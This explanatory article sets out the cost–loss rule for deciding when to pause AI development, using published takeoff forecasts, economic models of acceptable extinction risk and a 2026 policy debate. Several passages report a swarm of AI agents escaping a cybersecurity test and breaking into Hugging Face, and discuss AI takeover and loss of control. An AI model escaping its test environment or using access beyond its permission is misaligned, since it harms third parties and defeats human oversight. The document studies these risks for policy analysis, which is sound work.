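# Pause thresholds and published probabilities of rapid AI takeoff

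## The decision rule, the forecasts and the debate on pausing AI

A pause threshold is the probability of a rapid AI takeoff above which temporarily halting AI development has a lower expected cost than continuing. A takeoff is the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than they are, and a rapid one would take months or a few years. Researchers, forecasting groups and individual commentators have published probabilities of a rapid takeoff. Others have modelled the costs of a pause and the harms it might prevent, and a threshold follows from those models. Together, the forecasts and models address at what probability governments or companies should pause AI development, and whether the published probabilities are already above that level.

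### The cost–loss rule

The arithmetic comes from a simpler kind of decision, such as whether a fruit grower should run heaters on a night when there may be frost. Running them until morning costs C. If they stay off and frost comes, the grower loses a crop worth L. If the chance of frost is p, a grower who leaves the heaters off loses p × L on average, while one who runs them pays C whether or not frost comes. Running the heaters is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

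Suppose the heaters cost $2,000 to run and the crop is worth $40,000. The threshold is 2,000/40,000, or 5%. At a 3% chance of frost, doing nothing costs $1,200 on average, so the grower should leave the heaters off. At a 20% chance, it costs $8,000 on average, so the grower should light them, even though frost is unlikely.

The ratio C/L is a probability, so the grower can compare it directly with a forecast. The grower can use the forecast without understanding the weather, even if the forecaster knows nothing about fruit prices. The forecast does not have to be precise either. If one forecaster puts the chance of frost at 10% and another at 60%, the grower should light the heaters whichever is right. The disagreement would matter only if one of the forecasts were below 5%.

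Deciding whether to protect a crop from frost is simpler than deciding whether to pause AI. Heaters prevent all or nearly all of the damage, and they do not make frost more likely. C and L are both sums of money. The grower faces hundreds of nights, so it makes sense to minimise average cost, and after a few seasons anyone can check whether frost came on about a fifth of the nights with a 20% forecast. A pause in AI development might remove only part of the danger, or add to it if a less careful developer moved ahead. The loss may include human lives, and there will be no series of takeoffs against which to check the forecasts. The formula for AI therefore also needs terms for how dangerous a takeoff would be and how much of that danger a pause would remove.

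### What the terms mean

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, such as a 10% chance of a rapid takeoff by some date. Credences about takeoff usually rest on judgement and models, because there are no past takeoffs to count.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a machine better than itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the later literature to this argument. The term now covers any rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it only for a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or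 less.

An intelligence explosion might cause a rapid takeoff, but AI research could speed up a great deal and still stall before producing anything far beyond human ability. Definitions of "rapid" also vary widely. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of weeks or less. Most of the recent forecasts concern takeoffs lasting months or a few years. A person could, without contradiction, give 2% to a takeoff in Bostrom's sense and 40% to one that lasts two years, so a probability is of little use without a definition of the takeoff it refers to.

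A catastrophe means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A takeoff need not end in catastrophe. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. The most extreme possible harms they list are the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI systems at a given time. A proposal for a pause has to specify who halts and for how long. "Pacing", the word that dominated the debate in 2026, is weaker. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Many newspapers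 reported his plan simply as a call to slow down.

### How AI research by AI could produce a takeoff

AI companies already hand much of their own research to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

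In the feared loop, AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then improves AI software faster. Better software means more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same computers. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost at once, whereas factories take years to build new chips. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could sustain the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. To get this estimate, they divide the around ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the about 500,000 that a model uses on a task that would take a researcher one day. The range allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

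Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, every doubling of software quality also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then leads to more than one further doubling if r is above 1, so progress accelerates, but it slows if r is below 1.

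Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. At the average of these estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take about three and a half months and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

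That calculation is fragile. The 90% intervals around r reach down to 0.73 in one subfield and 0.38 in another, well within the range where progress fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may be due to bigger computers, which would make the estimate of r too high. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, while the standard growth theory that Ord sets out allows for a doubling at most, because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. Capping the effect at a doubling and leaving r unchanged gives about 23 months instead of 17. An explosion would still occur with that correction, but not if r were 0.9.

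Economists have a general reason to doubt a rapid takeoff. In a 2020 paper that Chan and colleagues cite, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that holding progress steady took ever more researchers in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Limited computing power could also slow a takeoff, because researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips that are also needed for other work. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025, from limited data, that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also say that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

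Two sceptical arguments from 2026 are weaker evidence against a rapid takeoff than they may seem. Ord shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time, which some economic models predict, requires the time taken by each cycle of AI improvement to shrink towards zero. Training runs that last three months or more prevent this. But a takeoff within two years does not require growth of this kind, and progress can be faster than exponential without it. Luuk argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which experiment to run but does not make the experiment run faster. In Luuk's model, a researcher who always chooses well finishes at most ten times as fast as one who chooses well a tenth of the time. When each test took a hundred times as long, even the perfect chooser needed about 900 units of time to finish instead of 9. Luuk accepts that this constraint is weak in purely digital work,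 and AI research is mostly digital. The argument therefore bears less on how fast AI could improve itself than on how soon an improved AI could master biology or manufacturing.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible.

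Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that slowing down to spend an extra year or two on safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

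Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted that the heads of rival laboratories publicly agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed too. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and the president's resistance all stood in the way of acting on that agreement. Amodei said that democracies acting alone could slow down by no more than the lead their companies hold over China's.

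Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. They want governments to see inside the companies' automated research, to prepare limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and to develop "options to pause specific AI R&D workloads". They also advise policymakers to weigh the risks of an unchecked explosion against the downsides of delayed progress and the potential for governments to abuse such powers. This is the grower's comparison without numbers. They don't put a number on the likelihood of an explosion either, writing only that automation "might soon trigger" one.

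Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Stan reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in, but a pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors.

### The opposition

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". "Whoever wins AI wins," he said of the contest with China. In these remarks Trump treats the danger as very unlikely and delay as very damaging, and either judgment would be enough to rule out a pause under the cost–loss rule. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a Congress too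 divided to act and allies of the president who thought the companies' fears were overblown or self-serving.

David Sacks, a former Trump official and an influential figure in Silicon Valley, raised a different objection, which applies even if the danger is real. He argued that if American companies slow down, less scrupulous adversaries will catch up. In the terms of the decision rule, he doubts that a pause would work. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that a refusal would show the campaign to be a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

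Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Takeoff probabilities cannot answer that objection, because it concerns who should set the pace.

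The White House settled on voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the big technology companies, and he and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies' side of the bargain was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

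In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. Yet he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment amounts to a threshold, though Amodei put no number on it.

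## How costs and losses give a threshold for pausing

Applying the grower's rule to a pause requires two more quantities. The danger given takeoff, q, is the probability of catastrophe if a rapid takeoff happens and nobody pauses. The effect of the pause, e, is the fraction of that danger the pause removes. For the grower, both equal 1.

Here C is the cost of the pause and L is the loss from the catastrophe, in the same unit. The credence p is the probability that, without a pause, a rapid takeoff would happen in the period the pause would affect. A forecast for the next ten years therefore does not give p for a six-month pause that starts tomorrow.

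### From four outcomes to a threshold

Governments or companies have to decide whether to pause before they know if a takeoff is coming, so there are four possible outcomes. With no pause and no takeoff, the cost is zero. With no pause and a takeoff, catastrophe follows with probability q, so the average cost is q·L. A pause costs C whether or not a takeoff was coming, and if one was, catastrophe still follows with probability q·(1 − e).

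| | Takeoff coming (probability p) | No takeoff coming (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | q·L | 0 |
| Pause | C + q·(1 − e)·L | C |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an expected cost of p·q·L without a pause and C + p·q·(1 − e)·L with one. Pausing is better when

C + p·q·(1 − e)·L < p·q·L.

Subtracting p·q·(1 − e)·L from both sides leaves C < p·q·e·L, and dividing by q·e·L gives the implied threshold:

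pause when p > p\* = C/(q·e·L).

The denominator is the average loss that a pause would avert if a takeoff were coming. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes similar thresholds as the cost of acting divided by the "protectable loss".

A pause could reduce the danger by preventing the takeoff or by giving safety researchers time to make it less dangerous. The value of e includes both effects and is unlikely to reach 1. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI companies, Gan (2026) separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using the current one. A pause removes the danger of building stronger models while it lasts, but existing models stay in use.

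### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a pause would cost 1, so that C/L is 1%. Suppose also that a takeoff without a pause would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe (q = 0.2), and that a pause would cut that chance by a quarter (e = 0.25), to 15%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If a takeoff was coming, the pause would avert a loss of 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 units on average. The pause is therefore worth its cost if the probability of a takeoff is more than one in five, so p\* is 20%.

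At a credence of 10%, continuing costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units on average and pausing costs 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so continuing is better. At 30%, continuing costs 6 and pausing costs 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so pausing is better. At 20% the two cost the same, even though four out of five pauses at that credence would turn out to be unnecessary.

The table gives p\* for other values of q and e, with the pause still costing 1% of the loss.

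| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05 | 200% | 80% | 40% |
| q = 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| q = 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 4% |

Halving q or e doubles the threshold, and so does doubling the cost of the pause. With q at 0.75, which Gan takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and e still at 0.25, the threshold would be about 5%. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if q and e could each be three times higher or lower than in the worked example, p\* could be anywhere from about 2% to 180%.

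### Using the probability of catastrophe instead

Multiplying both sides of the rule by q gives an equivalent test, which is to pause when p·q is greater than C/(e·L). The product p·q is the probability that a takeoff happens and ends in catastrophe. In the worked example, its threshold is 1%/0.25, or 4%.

This form is easier to use when a forecaster gives a single probability of human extinction or loss of control, because that number already includes q. But only the part of the probability that comes from a rapid takeoff in the relevant period counts. The p\* form is easier to use when the forecast is about takeoff itself. It also separates how fast AI will improve from how dangerous fast improvement would be, two questions on which people disagree for different reasons. Another advantage is that researchers can look for early signs of a takeoff, such as a jump in the pace of AI research.

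Someone who thinks a takeoff is 50% likely and would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. That is well above the 4% threshold, so on the other inputs of the example this person should favour a pause. Comparing the 10% with p\*, which is 20%, is an easy mistake. It counts q twice and so gives the opposite answer.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, found the same double counting in medicine. Their example is rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots from recurring but can cause bleeding. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug added a bleeding risk of 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, dividing 4.8% by 81% gives a threshold of 5.9%, and patients whose risk of another clot is higher than that should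 take the drug. Dividing the 5.9% by 7.1% gives 83%, which is a threshold for the probability of having the disease. Every patient in the trial had already had a clot, so their probability of having the disease was 100%. A doctor who compared the 7.1% risk of recurrence with the 83% threshold would wrongly withhold the drug.

### When a pause also delays the benefits

So far the calculation has used the same cost for a pause whether or not a takeoff is coming. But a pause would probably cost more if a takeoff is coming, because it would also postpone the medical cures and other benefits that a good outcome could bring.

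Let C0 be the cost of the pause if no takeoff was coming and C1 the cost if one was. C1 is an average, since the delay matters only in takeoffs that end well. Benefits that a catastrophe would destroy for good belong in L, and counting them in C1 as well would be a mistake. The expected cost of pausing is now (1 − p)·C0 + p·[C1 + q·(1 − e)·L], while continuing still costs p·q·L. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

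p\* = C0/(C0 + q·e·L − C1).

With L = 100, C0 = 1, C1 = 2 and the same q and e as before, p\* is 1/(1 + 5 − 2), or 25%. At that credence, continuing and pausing have the same expected cost, since 0.25 × 20 and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (2 + 15) both equal 5 units. If C1 equals C0, the formula reduces to the earlier one, which gives 20%. Both versions of p\* are special cases of Richardson's general formula for decisions with two actions and two possible events.

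Doubling the cost of the pause in takeoff worlds (C1) raised the threshold by only five percentage points, because the extra cost applies only if a takeoff is coming. Further increases in C1 raise the threshold faster, to 33% when C1 is 3, 50% when it is 4, and 100% when it is 5.

### Thresholds above 100%

When C1 reaches 5, the pause costs as much in a takeoff as the loss it averts. Above 5, no forecast could justify the pause on those inputs, because its cost would exceed the averted loss even if the takeoff were certain.

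The simpler formula can produce the same result. In the table above, a q of 0.05 and an e of 0.1 give a threshold of 200%. This means that even if a takeoff were certain, the pause would cost 1 unit and avert only half a unit of loss. No forecast can justify the pause under those inputs, so an argument about the pause has to be about the inputs.

With two separate costs, a percentage above 100 is harder to interpret, and once C1 is large enough the formula gives a negative number. It is safer to check first whether q·e·L is greater than C1. If it isn't, continuing is better whatever p is. The sign of e also needs checking. If a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead, as David Sacks argued, e could be negative. With e at −0.1 and the other inputs of the first example, the formula gives −50%. Pausing is then worse at every credence, even though every credence is above −50%,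 because it would cost money and add to the danger.

The threshold can also become extremely small if someone counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent, and so sets L at a million units instead of 100. With q and e as before, p\* falls to 0.002%, and almost any credence in a takeoff would justify a pause. The cost of the pause then hardly matters, and the decision depends mainly on whether e is positive or negative.

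### The rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists worked out the rule first. Richardson traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the usefulness of weather warnings. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier. They showed in 1955 that protecting whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L gives the lowest total expense over a long series of decisions.

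Richardson cites later studies that estimated C/L. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy found 2% to 5% for orchardists, which puts the grower with the $2,000 heaters at the top of the range. Others found about 3% for drying raisins, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. All of these users should act when bad weather is still unlikely.

In Carter's time, forecasters mostly just predicted rain or no rain. Carter assumed that they predicted whichever was more likely, which in effect gives every user a threshold of 50%. A fruit grower who waited for such a forecast of frost would lose many crops. Similarly, the claim that a rapid takeoff is unlikely does not settle whether to pause, because someone who makes it may put the probability at 40%, twice the threshold in the worked example.

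### The rule in medicine

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a threshold for treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

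This formula is the pause threshold with two costs in different notation. H corresponds to C0, the cost of pausing when no takeoff is coming. B corresponds to q·e·L − C1, the net gain from pausing when one is coming. In the 25% example, H is 1 and B is 5 − 2 = 3, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of running a test before deciding, which gives two thresholds. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and test in between. For AI, the closest equivalent to a test is measuring how much AI systems are speeding up their own development. Outsiders could do this only if they had the access to companies' automated research that Chan and colleagues want governments to have. Such a test is useful only if its result could change the decision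 and would arrive before the takeoff.

*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) allows for treatments that sometimes fail, as a pause might. It also gives the chance of success a treatment needs at a given probability of illness. The equivalent for a pause is the smallest share of the danger it must remove to be justified, C/(p·q·L). Someone with a 50% credence in takeoff, a q of 0.2 and a C/L of 1% should favour a pause that removes more than 10% of the danger. This version suits people who feel surer about the takeoff than about what a pause would achieve.

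Doctors respond to such thresholds, though not exactly as the formula prescribes. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, realistic cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. A model that combined the calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone. If governments behave similarly, a government that would regret a needless pause more than an ignored warning will wait for a probability higher than p\*.

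### How far the comparison with AI holds

Evacuating a city near a volcano is a closer precedent than frost or blood clots, because the decision is rare and lives are at stake. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the cost–loss rule to Vesuvius. They estimated that a three-month evacuation would cost about 8,000 euros per person and set the value of a life at 800,000 euros, a ratio of 1%. They assumed that, if the volcano erupted, the evacuation would save a tenth of the people in the danger zone. Dividing 1% by 0.10 gives a threshold of 10%. The tenth corresponds to q·e in the pause formula. The first worked example also had a cost ratio of 1%, but its q·e was 0.05, so its threshold was twice as high.

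Marzocchi and Woo point out that a scientist might consider a 10% chance of an eruption far too low to act on. They argue that officials can avoid this problem by setting the rule well before a crisis, so that scientists only have to supply the probability. This approach carries over to AI fairly easily. A government could decide now what probability would justify a pause and leave the forecasting to others.

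Thompson and Brier's result does not carry over, because it is about a long series of decisions and the world may face the decision to pause only a few times. Minimising expected cost can still be a reasonable way to make a single choice, but the justification is then a view about how to weigh risks, not savings over many decisions. Carter noted that even in weather forecasting, a user with limited capital should protect more often than C/L implies, to avoid a run of losses early on. Richardson gets the same result for risk-averse users, and thinks that most users probably are risk-averse. Risk aversion would therefore lower the threshold for a pause, provided that pausing makes the worst outcome less likely.

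The losses are also much harder to state. A grower knows the price of the crop, and the rivaroxaban figures come from a trial with about 1,200 patients. Even with those figures, Djulbegovic and Hozo's team found that patients differ so much in how they weigh a bleed against a clot that the 5.9% threshold could fall as low as 0.3%. At Vesuvius, the value of a life was based on a government offer of 30,000 euros to each family willing to move away, divided by the number of people in a family and by their chance of dying in an eruption. Wild et al. (2023), who applied the method to the volcanic field under Auckland, used four thresholds, one for each combination of two evacuation lengths and two values of life. They also warned that lost output per person leaves out stress, wider economic disruption and other costs of an evacuation.

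Nobody has comparable figures for a pause. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides, so e is close to a guess. Gan also declines to convert the risk of catastrophe and the value of lost AI services into a common unit, which the cost–loss rule requires. Richardson describes a way to manage without prices, which is to ask people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, and to vary the odds until they don't mind which they get. For AI, the question would be what chance of catastrophe someone would accept to avoid the cost of a one-year pause. The answer is that person's C/L, but it's hard to say what experience anyone could base it on.

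Forecasts of takeoff lack the track record that makes weather forecasts usable. If frost comes on only 10% of the nights with a 20% forecast, meteorologists can relabel those forecasts as 10%, as Richardson explains, and the grower can carry on as before. That correction requires many past forecasts with known outcomes.

Even with long records, the choice of forecasting method can determine whether a probability passes the threshold. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (2010) examined the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, and concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. Gulia et al. (2016) reanalyzed the same earthquake, including a change in the proportion of small to large tremors beforehand. This raised the estimated probability of the main shock a further fiftyfold, enough to pass the threshold for a short evacuation. Seismologists can test both methods on other earthquakes,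 but there are no other takeoffs, so anyone who compares a takeoff forecast with p\* has to judge it by its reasoning and the forecaster's record on other questions.

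## Thresholds implied by published models and proposals

Most published models of how much AI risk to accept concern a bigger choice than a temporary pause: whether to launch a transformative AI system now or never build one. A society that never builds it gives up everything a good outcome would bring, such as faster growth, new cures and longer lives. If U1 is the value of a future with safe AI and U0 the value of a future without AI, launching with a probability x of extinction is worth (1 − x)·U1 on average. Launching and abstaining are equally good when

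x\* = 1 − U0/U1.

This is C/L for a permanent pause that removes all the danger, because C is the U1 − U0 lost by abstaining and L is the U1 lost in extinction.

These thresholds apply to q, the danger given takeoff, and not to the credence p. The models assume that AI will transform the economy or medicine once someone launches it, unless it kills everyone. Doubt that a takeoff will happen therefore reduces the expected benefit and the expected danger in the same proportion, and does not change the choice. This makes C0 zero in the formula with two costs, so a pause is worthwhile either at every credence or at none. A real pause would also have costs if no takeoff was coming, such as lost revenue for AI companies, but these models leave them out.

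### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it and has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each of those years. Jones, a Stanford economist, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is therefore worth the danger if the annual risk is below about 1.7% (10% divided by six), which is the closest Jones comes to a threshold for a one-year pause.

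How long to keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

In Jones's model, people with logarithmic utility should use the AI for 40 years if the annual extinction risk is 1%. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and be 55 times richer if they survived. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should stop at once, whatever γ is. Jones made up both annual risk figures to show how the model behaves.

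A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. For γ = 2, Jones's figures make a year of life worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year is therefore worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with unlimited consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so a constant benefit of one unit a year has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50.

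Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and the future is worth 7 × 50 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the future is worth 350 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The break-even risk is then 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI brought unlimited wealth on its first day, the future would be worth 350 and the break-even risk would rise only to 7.1%. The table gives Jones's break-even risks for other cases.

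| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. Halving the death rate to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After discounting, it raises the value of a constant benefit from 50 to about 67, which alone justifies a risk of 25%. The ceiling on wellbeing does not limit this gain, because each extra year keeps its full value. That AI would halve mortality is an assumption of the model, and with γ at 2 it raises the acceptable risk about sixfold.

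Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a 10% chance that everybody dies. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower their cutoffs. The launch model also has no option to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can make it any safer, and then apply the calculation.

If lost output were the only cost of a pause, the same American figures would justify one for a very small reduction in risk. Jones puts the value of preventing one death at about $10 million, so cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 a person, or two and a half years of consumption. A pause that cost each person 1% of a year's consumption, or $400, would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.004 percentage points. The economic argument for accepting a substantial risk therefore depends on the lives that AI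 might save.

### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once, with a risk x of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

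Bostrom deliberately limits the paper to existing people and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that if future people count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. The 97% figure therefore depends on the assumption that only present people matter, which few governments would accept.

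Comparing "now" with "never" also says little about a pause, which ends. Bostrom summarises a simple timing model that Binder published in 2021, and the same reasoning covers Bostrom's own. Suppose that the risk of a launch today is r, that a year of safety work removes a fraction λ of it, and that waiting a year destroys a fraction b of what a successful launch would be worth. Waiting raises the chance of a good outcome by λ·r and costs b in the worlds where the launch would have gone well, which is b·(1 − r). Waiting another year is better when

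r > b/(λ + b).

Here λ plays the part of e, the fraction of the danger that a pause removes, and the threshold again applies to q.

In Binder's model the only goal is humanity's survival, so b is the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, causes extinction first. If b is 0.1% and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year, waiting improves the odds of survival as long as that risk is above about 1%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and thought AI could prevent it, would launch once the risk fell to 9%.

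The present people in Bostrom's analysis die at a rate of about one in 40 a year, so b is 2.5%. If safety work again removes 10% of the danger each year, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 20%. That threshold would rise to 56% if a year of work removed only 2% of the danger, and fall to 5% if it removed half.

Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Slow progress reduces risk too little to justify waiting, while fast progress soon brings it below the threshold for launching. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates. In most of his cases it is no more than a few years, and at low initial risks it is zero unless safety work is exceptionally productive.

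The threshold also varies from person to person. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year should want to wait until the risk is below 1%. A very old person with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should be willing to launch at a 50% risk. Bostrom draws the same contrast between the old and sick and the young and healthy. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom have little time left, favors going faster.

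#### When to pause

Safety research would probably speed up once researchers could work with the finished system. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, several years at roughly the pace before the system existed, and then very little progress. In his models, it is usually best to reach advanced AI quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it. In some cases it is worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. On this view, a pause in 2026 would have a small λ and a high threshold, while a pause just before deployment would have a large λ and a low threshold.

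The conclusion depends on whether the stage before deployment is safe. In Bostrom's models, all the danger comes at launch. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and an AI company could lose control of a system it never released.

Another objection is that a pause justified one year at a time might never end, if people kept expecting safety progress that failed to appear. In Bostrom's phased model the waiting does end, because the risk threshold for launching rises as safety progress slows. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and almost nothing reduces it. In another version, the developer does not know the risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut it by a fifth. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests keep passing and to wait if they keep failing, typically for no more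 than a year or two unless the initial risk was high.

In practice, politics may matter more than this calculation. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He also lists ways a pause could increase the danger, such as driving work underground or into the military, or letting chips and algorithms accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. These effects would lower λ, perhaps below zero.

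### A monthly limit on risk

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed limits on American companies that the government could introduce one after another. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers. The most ambitious is a direct limit on risk, for instance that each company "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company near the limit could slow down or switch to safer methods.

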